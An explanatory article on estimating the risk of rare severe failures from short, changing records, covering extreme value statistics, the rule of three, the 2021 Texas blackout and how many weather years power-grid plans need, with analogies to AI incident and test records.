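# Estimating tail risks of AI failures from short and changing incident records

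## What a tail estimate is and what a short record leaves out

Tail risk is the chance and size of outcomes far more severe than the usual ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with it, took shape in the 1920s and 1930s. Civil engineers became its first serious users in the 1950s because they had to design structures to withstand forces greater than any on record. Insurers and financial firms followed, according to Coles (2001) in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, a standard textbook. In *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence*, de Carvalho and Richards (2026) write that nearly a century passed before extreme value theory and AI research began to connect in earnest.

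If an AI system has run for two years without a disaster, the chance of one next year is clearly not zero, but the record is not enough to determine what it is. Collections of AI incidents (recorded events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) cover only a few years, and developers often replace the systems within months. Weather statisticians have worked on the same problem for longer, and some of their records are now long enough to show how estimates from shorter records went wrong.

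### Frequency, severity and exposure

A bare count of incidents mixes up several quantities. Frequency is how often failures happen per unit of use, and severity is how bad each failure is. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have happened, such as miles driven, queries answered or test runs. If a product has five incidents one year and ten the next while its use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, although a headline would report a doubling. The number of failures worse than some level x to expect is a product:

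expected number = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures worse than x

A few years of heavy use can provide enough data to estimate the middle factor quite well for small failures. The last factor is harder to estimate, because any figure for it is an extrapolation if no failure has yet reached x.

The unit of exposure also matters. In drug safety, *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends a binomial calculation when the denominator is a number of patients and a Poisson calculation when it is patient-years, because a patient who takes a drug for ten years has far more time to be harmed than one who takes it for a week. Similarly, one answered query is a reasonable trial for a chatbot, but an agent that works unattended for days has many chances to fail in one task, so hours of operation may be the better unit.

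### Return periods

Engineers usually express the rarity of a severe event as a return period, which is the average time between events at least as severe as a given level, under a stated model. That level is called the return level. If the chance of reaching it in any one year is p, the return period is 1/p years, so a 1-in-100-year flood has a 1% chance each year.

A 1-in-100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. If years are independent, the chance that 40 of them pass without one is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. About two thirds of 40-year records therefore contain no such flood, and a simple count of floods gives a rate of zero. In the remaining third, the same count overestimates the rate, giving at least one flood in 40 years. The chance that a 100-year record contains none is still 0.37.

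Long return periods are also easy to misread. Coles prefers to describe a 1-in-1,000-year sea level as one that has a low probability of occurring in a given year under current conditions. Coles regards the "1-in-1,000-year" phrase as meaningful only if the process stays stable, and no one knows what the climate will do over the next thousand years. The annual reading suits AI better too, since no one expects today's models to be in service that long.

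### The rule of three

When the record contains no failures at all, there is still something to calculate. Take n independent trials, each with the same unknown failure probability p. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the failure probability after n trials with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and gave it as valid for n above 30.

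Suppose an AI system passes 1,000 test runs without a failure and then goes into service for ten million uses. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is compatible with 30,000 failures in service. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean runs. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of passing the original test and would then fail about ten times in service. Whether ten failures matter depends on their severity, which a pass-or-fail test does not measure.

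The 30,000 is a bound, but people often use it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show why this is a mistake with the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on the false-positive rate. If this seemingly cautious figure is used as the rate, the chance that Casey really had the disorder is 1.8%. With Winkler and colleagues' own best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance is 5.3%, so the cautious figure made the danger look almost three times smaller.

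Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a prior distribution, which describes what one believed about p before the trials, and update it with the results. But with zero failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Two common "uninformative" priors give different estimates from the same 1,000 clean runs. A uniform prior gives an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 failures in ten million uses. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near zero and one, gives about 5,000 failures.

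Real background knowledge helps much more. In one of their examples, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three put the 95% upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But doctors knew the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure, the 95% limit for the new agent fell to 0.11%. This method is sound if the new agent resembles the old one. The equivalent for AI is to base the prior on an earlier model's failure rate. This is weakest when the new model can do things the earlier one could not.

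### Two families of distributions for the largest events

The rule of three uses only passes and failures. A record of event sizes is more informative, because moderately large events provide some information about very large ones. Coles gives the example of using ten years of measured sea levels to design a sea wall that must last 100 years. Extreme value theory offers two ways to extrapolate from the short record to the longer period.

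The older method is block maxima. The analyst divides the record into equal blocks, normally years, keeps only the largest value in each and fits a distribution to those maxima. A theorem similar to the central limit theorem says which distribution to use. If the maxima of ever larger blocks, suitably rescaled, settle down to any distribution at all, it belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family:

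G(z) = exp{ −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) }

G(z) is the probability that the block's maximum is at most z, and the formula applies where 1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ is positive. The location parameter μ shifts the distribution up or down. The scale parameter σ, always positive, sets how widely the maxima spread. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the probability of larger values falls. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{ −exp(−(z − μ)/σ) }, the Gumbel distribution, which also underlies one method of forecasting rare harmful outputs from language models.

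Block maxima waste data. A year with three great storms contributes one number, and so does a year with none. The alternative, peaks over threshold, keeps every event above a high threshold u and models the excess y, the amount by which the event passes u. For a high enough threshold the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

H(y) is the probability that an excess is at most y. The threshold takes the place of a location parameter. The scale σ differs from the one in the GEV and generally changes with the threshold, but ξ is the same in both families. At ξ = 0 the formula reduces to the exponential distribution, 1 − exp(−y/σ).

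Coles applies the second method to 48 years of daily rainfall. Using every day with more than 30 mm of rain gives 152 data points, compared with 48 from annual maxima. The fit gives ξ = 0.184, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.383, and a 100-year level of 106 mm, with an interval from 66 to 147 mm. The true 100-year level is very unlikely to be as low as 66 mm, because daily rainfall exceeded that amount six times in the 48 years. Coles recommends a more careful calculation that allows the interval to be asymmetric.

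In both methods, a low threshold or a short block biases the fit by including ordinary events that the theory does not cover, but a high threshold or a long block leaves too few events to fit.

Coles concedes a deeper objection, that no theorem about limits can guarantee how a real process behaves at levels it has never reached. The defence is that engineers have to extrapolate anyway and do better with a method that has some rationale. On this view, the published margins of error are best read as minimums, because they are calculated by assuming the model is correct.

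### The shape parameter

The answer to a tail question depends mostly on ξ. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The variance is finite only when ξ is below 1/2, and the mean only when ξ is below 1 (Gilleland, 2023, lecture slides on the GEV).

The effect on return levels is easy to compute. If on average one event a year passes the threshold, the excess with a return period of N years is

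(σ/ξ) × (N^ξ − 1)

or σ × ln N when ξ = 0. With σ = 1, this gives:

| ξ | Kind of tail | 10-year excess | 40-year excess | 1,000-year excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | upper limit at 5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 0 | exponential | 2.3 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | heavy | 4.3 | 10.6 | 61 |
| 1 | heavy, infinite mean | 9 | 39 | 999 |

Changing only ξ makes the largest answer five times the smallest at ten years and more than 260 times the smallest at a thousand years.

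Physical knowledge narrows the range of ξ a little. Analysts usually get a negative ξ for temperature and a zero or positive one for rain and snow, according to *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016). Beyond that, they have to estimate ξ from the data, and short records give poor estimates.

The best evidence for this comes from Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis's *The battle of extreme value distributions* (2013). They fitted GEV distributions to 15,137 rainfall records from around the world. In records of 40 to 50 years, the estimates of ξ averaged 0.077, and 90% of them fell between −0.15 and 0.31. In records of 121 years or more, the average was 0.116 and the range was much narrower. For the two ends of the short-record range, the formula above gives 1,000-year excesses of 4.3 and 24. Some of the spread in ξ reflects real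 differences between places, but most of it is noise. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis cut long records into pieces to isolate the effect of length, and concluded that the true values of ξ have a standard deviation of about 0.045, compared with 0.141 for the estimates from short records.

Short records also make the tail look lighter on average, and they more often suggest an upper limit that does not exist. The estimated ξ was negative, which implies such a limit, for 28% of the 40-to-50-year records and 9% of the longest. The curves that Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis fitted to their results imply that a ten-year record would give an average estimate of about 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.30, which is too imprecise to distinguish a bounded tail from a very heavy one. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) likewise found that, for peaks over threshold, the estimated shape depends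 on the length of the record and on the threshold.

Venezuela's rainfall in December 1999 shows how serious such an error can be. From 1961 until shortly before then, the most rain recorded in a day at Maiquetía airport, on the coast near Caracas, was 140 mm. Süveges and Davison report in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* (2010) that analysts had described the annual maxima with a Gumbel distribution, which fixes ξ at zero, and that the usual checks showed no sign of a bad fit. From 14 to 16 December, the airport recorded 120, 410.4 and 290 mm on successive days, according to *Dragon-kings* (2012). Landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people.

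*Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports that a fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 implied a return period of about 18 million years for a day with 410.4 mm of rain. A more refined analysis, which Süveges and Davison cite, put it at roughly 150 years. In *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, Coles and Pericchi (2003) also found the event far more plausible than earlier analyses had. They used all the available data, carried the uncertainty through to the final estimate and allowed for change over time. They did this after the disaster, and they admit that it is easy to be wise in hindsight. Still, the estimate fell from millions of years to about 150 with the choice of model, so the first figure did not measure anything in the record.

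### Independence, complete recording and an unchanging process

The basic versions of all these methods assume that events are independent, that the record is complete and that the process that produces the events does not change. AI incident records fit each of these assumptions poorly.

Dependence between observations reduces the effective size of a record. Extreme events tend to cluster. For example, one bitterly cold day often follows another. In five winters of temperatures from Wooster, Ohio, Coles found that days beyond the threshold came in groups averaging two to six days, depending on how a group was defined. The standard remedy is to keep only the worst day of each cluster. Tests of AI systems can have the same problem. If 1,000 clean runs consist of 50 prompts repeated 20 times each, and repeats of a prompt always give the same result, the test effectively contains 50 independent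 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 6%, twenty times the 0.3% that 1,000 independent runs would give.

Incomplete recording has a similar effect. If observers notice only one failure in ten, 1,000 runs with no observed failure support a bound of 3% rather than 0.3%. A factor of ten is realistic in medicine, where *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests multiplying observed cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official drug safety guidance advises companies not to derive frequencies from voluntary reports at all. For a side effect that never appeared in the trials, the guidance recommends the rule of three, even though this can make a very rare effect look more common than it is. To interpret a claim of "zero events", readers therefore need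 to know how thoroughly anyone searched for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* asks reviewers to look for both.

Nonstationarity is change over time in the process that produces the events, so old data describe a different process from the present one. Statisticians can let μ or σ depend on time or on a covariate, a measured quantity such as global temperature or model capability, but then they must estimate more numbers from the same short record. Without such a model, they may have to discard old data. If 900 of the 1,000 clean runs tested last year's version of a system and 100 tested the current one, the current version's record supports a bound of 3%. The other 900 runs are evidence about the current version only to the extent that the two versions fail in the same way, which the runs cannot establish.

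A compound event is a harmful event produced by several conditions together, none of which need be extreme alone. Separate records of each condition are not enough to estimate the chance of the combination. Suppose that severe cold and still air each occur on one winter day in 20. They coincide on one day in 400 if they are independent, but on one day in 20 if the same weather pattern always brings both. The Venezuelan storm was partly a compound event, since the three days of torrential rain followed an unusually wet fortnight. A series of annual maxima records only a single number for 1999, 410.4 mm.

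## The Texas blackout of February 2021

In February 2021, severe cold left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without electricity, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of an inquiry by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids.

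The grid had gone 17 years without a comparable failure. Researchers could later use the longer record of Texas weather to check how misleading that short outage record had been.

### How the failures combined

Cold raised demand and cut supply at the same time. Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021) report in *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* that demand rose from around 40 gigawatts (GW) on 10 February to more than 70 GW on 14 and 15 February. Wind turbines failed first, as ice formed on their blades. By 13 February, about 13 GW of wind power was out, compared with 5 GW of gas. On 15 February, gas plants failed in quick succession as the average temperature at their sites dropped below −8.8 °C, and coal plants went offline at around −10 °C. Of the 62 GW of thermal capacity (mostly gas and coal) that should have been available, 25.4 GW failed, including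 20.1 GW of gas. With wind included, 44.4 GW was out at the worst point.

The failures also made each other worse. Gas wells had begun to freeze about a week earlier. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half of January's average, so some plants that had not frozen ran short of fuel. When operators cut customers' power to balance the grid, they also cut power to some gas facilities that supplied power plants. Texas could import little power because its links to other grids can carry only slightly more than 1 GW, whereas the operator of a neighbouring grid imported nearly 13 GW from the east.

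The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Generators kept failing, and the grid's frequency fell to a critical level and stayed there for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, another 17 GW of plants would have disconnected automatically, possibly blacking out the whole system. ERCOT's cuts reached 20 GW that evening and lasted more than 70 hours. Gruber and colleagues count 107 hours of lost load, or unmet demand. Their figure is higher because they compare the available capacity with a model's estimate of what customers would have used.

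FERC and NERC found that 81% of freeze-related outages in Texas and the neighbouring states happened at temperatures above the generating unit's stated lower design limit, so most of the equipment that froze should have kept working.

### What the grid operator had planned for

Three months earlier, ERCOT (2020) had published its winter assessment. It expected demand to peak at 57.7 GW, based on average weather at winter peaks between 2004 and 2018, and capacity to be 82.5 GW. NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) reported a reserve margin of nearly 50%, based on the same demand forecast and a similar capacity.

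ERCOT also worked through some harsher scenarios. This was the worst of them:

| Item | GW |
|---|---|
| Expected capacity | 82.5 |
| Normal winter peak demand | −57.7 |
| Extra demand in a winter like 2011 | −9.5 |
| Plants closed for maintenance | −4.1 |
| Typical breakdowns during extreme demand | −5.3 |
| Further breakdowns, up to the 95th percentile | −4.5 |
| Capacity left over | 1.4 |

ERCOT later estimated that demand in February 2021 would have reached 76.8 GW without the power cuts, 9.6 GW more than in this scenario. Unavailable capacity averaged 34 GW for over two days, compared with about 14 GW in the scenario. The error on outages was about 20 GW, roughly twice the error on demand.

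The scenario's figures came from short, recent records. ERCOT based its extreme demand figure on the 2011 winter, adjusted for economic growth. FERC and NERC list the result as a level that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding, which makes it only a 10-year return level. The breakdown figures came from three winters. The 95th percentile was calculated from weekday mornings, so breakdowns would exceed it in about one in 20 weekday morning hours. ERCOT also added an allowance for fuel shortages, based on one cold day in January 2018.

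ERCOT had also considered very low wind, but only alongside normal demand. FERC and NERC point out that adding it to the worst case would have removed 5.3 GW of supply, turning the surplus of 1.4 GW into a shortfall of 3.9 GW. The real shortfall was much larger, but this calculation would have shown that conditions ERCOT already thought possible could cause a blackout if they coincided.

The ordinary demand forecasts had a poor record too. NERC slides comparing forecast and actual winter peaks from 2011 to 2021 show that actual demand was about 25% above the forecast in four of those eleven winters. A forecast that assumes average weather will be far too low whenever there is a severe cold spell.

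ERCOT modeled extreme demand on the winter of 2011. In February of that year, it had cut customers' power for 7 hours and 24 minutes. FERC and NERC then recommended that plant owners maintain heating and insulation on vulnerable equipment, and that they consider designing new plants for the lowest temperature on record in the nearest city. But owners did not have to meet any common temperature standard. ERCOT and the regional reliability body began inspecting 75 to 80 generating units a year. ERCOT lost less capacity to frozen instruments in later cold spells, but none of those spells was as cold at the gas plants as February 2021. By then, 26 units in ERCOT's area still had no plan for winter weather.

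After the blackout, ERCOT acknowledged that it had failed to communicate the potential risks before the winter (Utility Dive, 2021), and it added more extreme scenarios to its assessments. But the highest peak in its assessment for the next winter was 72.8 GW (S&P Global, 2021), 4 GW below the estimated demand of February 2021.

### Older winters on the present grid

In *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021) estimated how much heating today's population would have needed in past cold spells. For every hour since 1950, they calculated the gap between the outdoor temperature and 65 °F (about 18 °C) and averaged it across the grid's territory, weighted by 2020 population. Over the worst six hours, the December 1989 storm was substantially more severe than the 2021 storm. Over two days, the two were about equal, and the cold spells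 of 1951 and 1983 came close. ERCOT had based its extreme case on the 2011 storm, which was "quite modest by comparison".

Doss-Gollin and colleagues then fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the annual maxima up to 2020. Because they left out 2021, a planner could have calculated the same return periods beforehand. In most of the grid's territory, the cold of February 2021 had a local return period below 50 years. The return period was longer in a band from south-central to south-east Texas, which contains much of the state's population and gas-fired generation. They warn that these return periods depend on the estimation method, which is to be expected with only 70 annual maxima.

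A temperature record alone cannot show how a cold spell would affect the grid. In December 1989, Texas had less than three hours of rolling blackouts, even though the weather was by some measures worse than in 2021. Estimating how often the present grid would fail requires modeling its demand and its breakdowns together.

Gruber and colleagues did this by simulating the 2021 grid hour by hour under 71 years of reconstructed weather. They predicted demand from the temperature, the hour, the day of the week and the season, with a fourth-power term for temperature because demand climbs steeply in severe cold. For supply, they set a threshold for each type of plant at the temperature where its outages had jumped most sharply in February 2021. Whenever the temperature at those plants falls below the threshold, the model removes about as much capacity as failed in 2021. The capacity returns gradually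 once at least ten hours have passed and the temperature has risen above freezing. The model counts any demand above the remaining capacity in each hour as lost load.

The simulation gave nine severe deficits in 71 years. The largest was in 2021, at 1.39 terawatt-hours (TWh), followed by 0.98 TWh for the weather of 1989. The frosts of 1951 and 1989 were colder, but the 2021 frost stood out for its length, for which a GEV fit gave a return period of 141 years. The plants failed early in the cold spell, and the continuing frost kept them offline. The coldest hours also came at a time of day and week when demand was already high.

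The 141-year return period applies to the most unusual feature of the 2021 weather, not to the blackout itself, and it was estimated from a record half that long. The grid can also fail in a shorter frost. In the simulation, severe deficits of any length occurred about once every eight years.

### What 17 quiet years could show

Nine events in 71 years is a rate of 0.127 a year. If such events arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of none in 17 years is

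e^(−0.127 × 17) = e^(−2.16) ≈ 0.12

A grid that averaged one severe deficit every eight years had about a 12% chance of getting through 2004 to 2020 without one. For 17 years with no events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/17, or about 0.18 a year. The weather record later implied a rate of 0.127 a year, which is well below that bound, so the outage record was compatible with it. The mistake was to infer a low rate from the lack of severe deficits.

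Whether those years count as quiet depends on how severe an event must be to be counted. They include the blackouts of February 2011, and counting those as one event raises the 95% upper bound to about 0.28 a year.

Years are also a poor measure of exposure here. The gas plants began to fail rapidly at −8.8 °C, the lowest average temperature at their sites in 17 years. Their record over those years therefore contained no trials of such cold, and the rule of three gives no bound without trials. An AI system's clean test record has the same gap if none of the tests included the condition that makes the system fail.

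Gruber and colleagues estimated that protecting the whole system against cold would avoid $11.7 billion in losses over 30 years, and that the benefit would exceed the cost for most of the plants that failed. But the benefit for an owner depends on when the next severe frost comes. In 1.7% of the simulated 30-year periods there was no deficit, so an owner who had paid for protection would have gained nothing from it.

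### How far the simulation can be trusted

The count of nine depends on outage thresholds that Gruber and colleagues took from a single event. When they raised every threshold by 3 °C, the total lost load over 71 years rose from about 6 TWh to more than 16 TWh. When they lowered every threshold by 3 °C, it fell to less than 2 TWh. The ranking of events also changes. If plants fail at temperatures 1.5 °C higher, 1983 overtakes 2021 as the worst year. If they also begin to recover at a temperature 1.5 °C lower, 1989 overtakes 2021 too. Since 2021 never ranks below third in these tests, its place among the worst three is better supported than its place at the top.

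Gruber and colleagues argue that planners should have expected severe deficits even before 2021, because leaving the 2021 event out of the calculation reduces the avoided loss only from $11.7 billion to $9.2 billion. But this calculation leaves out only the 2021 weather and still uses outage thresholds taken from the same event. A planner in 2020 could have known how cold past winters had been, but would have had to guess the temperature at which the plants would fail.

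Warming could make the older winters a poor guide to the present. Average temperatures in Texas have risen by about 0.017 °C a year since 1950, but Gruber and colleagues found no significant trend in severe frosts. This is weak evidence that frosts have not changed, since only ten years in the record had a minimum below −8 °C. As a check, they adjusted the temperatures in past frosts for warming at the average rate. The number of severe deficits fell from nine to eight, and the total lost load fell from 6.1 to 4.4 TWh. Moving all the thresholds by 3 °C had a larger effect.

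The number of deficits changed much more, rising from 9 to 48, when Gruber and colleagues modelled breakdowns with a separate outage curve for each plant instead of a threshold for each type of plant. Most of the additional deficits were minor, and total lost load rose only to 9.7 TWh. Local temperature does not fully explain the failures, since 25% of gas plants and 50% of coal plants failed while the temperature at the plant was above freezing. Some had lost their fuel supply or tripped because of trouble elsewhere on the grid. Curves that attribute such failures to local temperature will probably predict blackouts in mild cold.

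Gruber and colleagues reject the count of 48 as unrealistic because nothing like it appears in the data from 2004 onwards. The arithmetic supports them, since 48 events in 71 years is a rate of 0.68 a year, and at that rate the probability of 17 years without an event is about 1 in 100,000. Allowing for one event, in 2011, raises that probability only to about 1 in 8,000. However, the outage record was far too short to rule out one blackout every eight years.

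## How many weather years a power system plan needs

The Texas simulation ran an existing grid through past winters. Planners of future grids also have to decide what to build, and their decision depends on the weather data they use. Most studies use a single year of past weather data, called a weather year, according to *Designing a sector-coupled European energy system robust to 60 years* (Gøtske, Andresen and colleagues, 2024). The choice of weather data matters more as wind and solar power grow, because the weather then drives supply as well as demand.

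Planners of such grids worry most about wind and solar droughts, long spells of low output often called Dunkelflaute (German for "dark doldrums"). The term has no agreed definition. Kittel, Roth and Schill (2024), in *Long-duration electricity storage needs for coping with Dunkelflaute events in Europe*, note that people have used it for anything from a few hours to two weeks. They propose reserving it for long periods, mainly in winter, when renewable output falls short of demand.

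### Why a least-cost plan fails in other years

Capacity planning is usually an optimisation problem. A computer model chooses how much of each technology to build and how to run it in every time step of the weather data. It looks for the combination with the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum of (fixed cost × capacity) + sum of (running cost × output)

In every time step, the books must balance:

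generation + discharge from storage = demand + charging of storage + unused generation

A wind farm can produce at most its capacity multiplied by its capacity factor, the share of full output that the weather allows at that moment. Storage can discharge only the energy it already holds.

Every unit of capacity adds to the cost, so the model builds just enough to get through the hardest periods in its data, which may amount to one windless week. If another year has a worse week, the plan falls short. The model also plans with perfect foresight, meaning that it uses the whole year's weather as an input, so it can fill its storage just before the wind drops, which real operators cannot count on doing.

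A simplified case shows how much extra data helps. Suppose that one number, such as the largest shortfall of wind and solar power, determines how hard a year is. A plan built on n years covers the hardest of them. If the climate is stable and the years are independent, the hardest of n + m years is equally likely to be any one of them. The chance that the plan also survives m new years is therefore

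n/(n + m)

A one-year plan has a 1 in 11 chance of surviving ten new years, and a ten-year plan has an even chance.

### Testing plans on unseen years

Ruggles, Virgüez and colleagues measured the effect for the contiguous United States in *Planning reliable wind- and solar-based electricity systems* (2024). They used 42 years of weather, from 1979 to 2020, to calculate wind output, solar output and electricity demand in four-hour steps. The calculated demand depended on temperature, so it rose during the heat waves in the record.

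They then planned least-cost systems on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 15, 25 or 40 years of data, allowing no lost load. They fixed the capacities and ran each system through ten randomly chosen years that had not been used to plan it. Machine learning researchers use the same method, called held-out testing, to check that a model has not merely fitted its training data. Across three mixes of technology, the tests covered 114,600 years of operation.

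| Mix | Average lost load in tests, one planning year | Planning years before at least half of the ten-year tests had no lost load |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and batteries | 0.082% of demand | 40 |
| The same, plus gas plants supplying up to 5% of demand | 0.0074% | 15 |
| Wind, solar and batteries, plus hydrogen storage | 1.00% | 40 |

A loss of 0.082% equals about seven hours of average demand a year, and a loss of 1% equals nearly 88 hours. Adding a second planning year cut the lost load by more than half in every mix.

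Hydrogen storage made the one-year plans less reliable. A system with only batteries has to overbuild, and in an average one-year plan 60% of its available wind and solar energy goes unused. That probably leaves some slack for other years. Hydrogen can carry energy between seasons, so the model can build a cheaper system sized more closely to the needs of its one year.

Gas plants helped because their output does not depend on the weather. Ruggles and colleagues applied the 5% limit during planning but lifted it for the tests, so the 15-year result applies to a grid that may burn more gas than planned in a bad year.

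The year counts also need correcting, because Ruggles and colleagues drew the planning years with replacement, so the same year could appear more than once in a plan. Their "40-year" plans typically contained only 25 to 28 distinct years. Random draws of 25 years from 42 contain about 19 distinct years on average, and draws of 15 contain about 13. Since they tried no lengths between 25 and 40, the threshold for wind, solar and batteries lies between about 19 and 26 distinct years. This range is rough because they made only 20 of the longest plans for each mix. With 20 plans, a survival rate near one half has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

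For the mix with gas, the same correction puts the threshold between about 9 and 13 distinct years, close to the ten that the simple formula gives. The other two mixes needed about twice as many, possibly because they can fail in more than one way. If two unrelated kinds of bad weather could each break the system, its chance of surviving ten new years would be (n/(n + 10))², which reaches 50% at about 24 years of data.

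An even chance of ten years without lost load is also a modest standard, since up to half of the plans that meet it still fail during the decade. But the test counts any shortage as a failure, however small.

Planning with longer weather records made every mix more expensive. With gas, the average cost of electricity rose by only 3.0% between the one-year and 40-year plans, and the main change was 39% more gas capacity. The mix of wind, solar and batteries changed much more, with solar capacity rising by 71%, battery capacity rising by 110% and wind capacity falling by 18%. Longer records were more likely to include a severe wind drought, which made wind a less dependable choice.

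The model treats the country as a single point with no limits on transmission, so wind anywhere can serve demand anywhere. A real grid would also face regional shortages, which could change the thresholds.

The basic result applies beyond power grids. If an AI developer adjusts a safeguard until it stops every known incident, the developer can no longer use those incidents to estimate how well it will stop new ones.

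### Why the costliest design was not the safest

Gøtske and colleagues designed 62 net-zero energy systems for Europe, one for each weather year from 1960 to 2021, and tested each design on the weather of the other 61 years. Their model included heating, transport and industry as well as electricity. It allowed backup plants that burn gas or oil, but any emissions in the tests were taxed.

The designs cost an average of €803 billion a year, and their costs varied by about 10%. The most expensive came from 2010, which had the least wind of any year and the second-highest demand for heating. But eight other designs avoided shortages better, and the best came from 1968.

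The weather of 2010 was poor all year, but its windless spells were fairly mild and did not coincide with other problems. In early December 1968, the wind dropped for about a week in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Denmark while hydropower was low and heating demand was high. In January 1966, two days of very low wind in France and Germany coincided with unusual cold. To meet demand during these events, the model's designs for 1966 and 1968 included backup plants that would run for only a few hours a year. The same plants helped in other hard years. With these designs, the largest shortage in any year stayed below about 2% of Europe's average hourly electricity demand.

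Annual averages would not have singled out either year. Both had about average annual heating demand and hydropower, and eight other years had less wind.

However, Gøtske and colleagues could identify 1968 as the best design year only after comparing all 62 designs on the same record, so its success is partly hindsight. A planner with a shorter record might not have had 1968 to choose. Gøtske and colleagues also used the same cooling demand in every year, so they could not have detected a summer shortage caused by air conditioning.

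### The worst year depends on the system and the measure

Finding the hardest periods from weather data alone would take much less computation. The usual way is to look for the highest net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. Grochowicz, van Greevenbroek and Bloomfield (2024), in *Using power system modelling outputs to identify weather-induced extreme events*, compared this method with one based on shadow prices. A shadow price is how much the total cost of the system would fall if demand at one place and time were one unit lower. It is high when meeting that demand requires building extra infrastructure.

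They planned a European grid for each of 40 weather years, then looked for periods of up to two weeks in which demand multiplied by its shadow price came to at least €100 billion. They found 32 such events, all between November and February, with an average length of seven days. Net load was not a reliable way to identify these events because it leaves out storage and transmission. For example, a difficult week had kept some hydrogen stores from filling before a windless week in December 2007.

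As a check, Grochowicz and colleagues ran all 40 designs through all 40 years. They found that 31 of the 32 events overlapped with the week of highest lost load in that year. This supports the method, though both calculations use the same model of the grid, so an error in that model would affect both.

Grochowicz, Bloomfield and Victoria (2026), in *Resilience metrics to guide back-up investments in the power system*, extended the record to 80 years. They found that a winter can be hard because it is cold and still for months or because of a single severe week, and that different years were worst by each measure. The winter of 1941/42 was among the most expensive to plan for, although it contained none of the short extreme events. The modelled system needed almost no backup capacity for 2019/20, but 77 GW for 1965/66.

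Kittel and colleagues studied storage instead. They planned a fully renewable European grid for each winter in a 35-year record, with links between countries at the level grid operators expect by 2050. The median year required 170 TWh of long-duration storage, mostly hydrogen in underground caverns. The winter of 1996/97 required 351 TWh, or about 7% of Europe's yearly electricity demand. Many countries had their worst drought at the same time, so few had power to spare for their neighbours.

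The second-hardest winter, 1984/85, needed about 247 TWh, so a record without 1996/97 would have made the largest requirement look 30% smaller. The long-term scenarios in Europe's 2022 ten-year network plan left out 1996/97, since they used only the weather of 1995, 2008 and 2009. The winters that overlap with those years needed between 103 and 239 TWh.

| Study | Record | Measure | Hardest year |
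|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtske and colleagues | 1960–2021 | total cost | 2010 |
| Gøtske and colleagues | 1960–2021 | largest brief shortage | 1968 |
| Kittel and colleagues | 1982–2016 | storage required | 1996/97 |
| Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) | 1941–2021 | total cost | 1962/63 and 1941/42 |
| Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) | 1941–2021 | highest net load | 1965/66 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the records, since a study whose data start in 1982 cannot identify a problem in 1966. But Gøtske's and Grochowicz's studies each found different worst years within a single record. A return period for "the worst year" therefore means little unless the planner specifies which system is at risk and what counts as harm.

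### Turning weather into power

More weather data cannot correct an error that affects every year. Planners use models to estimate how much electricity wind and sunlight will produce. In *Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?*, Karkossa, Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choices in this conversion matter. They took 85 years of European weather and changed one modelling choice at a time, such as turbine height or the correction for known errors in the wind data. They then planned a grid for each of five especially hard weather years.

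The total capacity needed varied by 430 GW across the five years. Changing the modelling choices altered it by up to 295 to 480 GW, depending on the year. These choices mainly changed how much electricity the grid could still generate during a drought, and hardly affected how often droughts occurred or how long they lasted.

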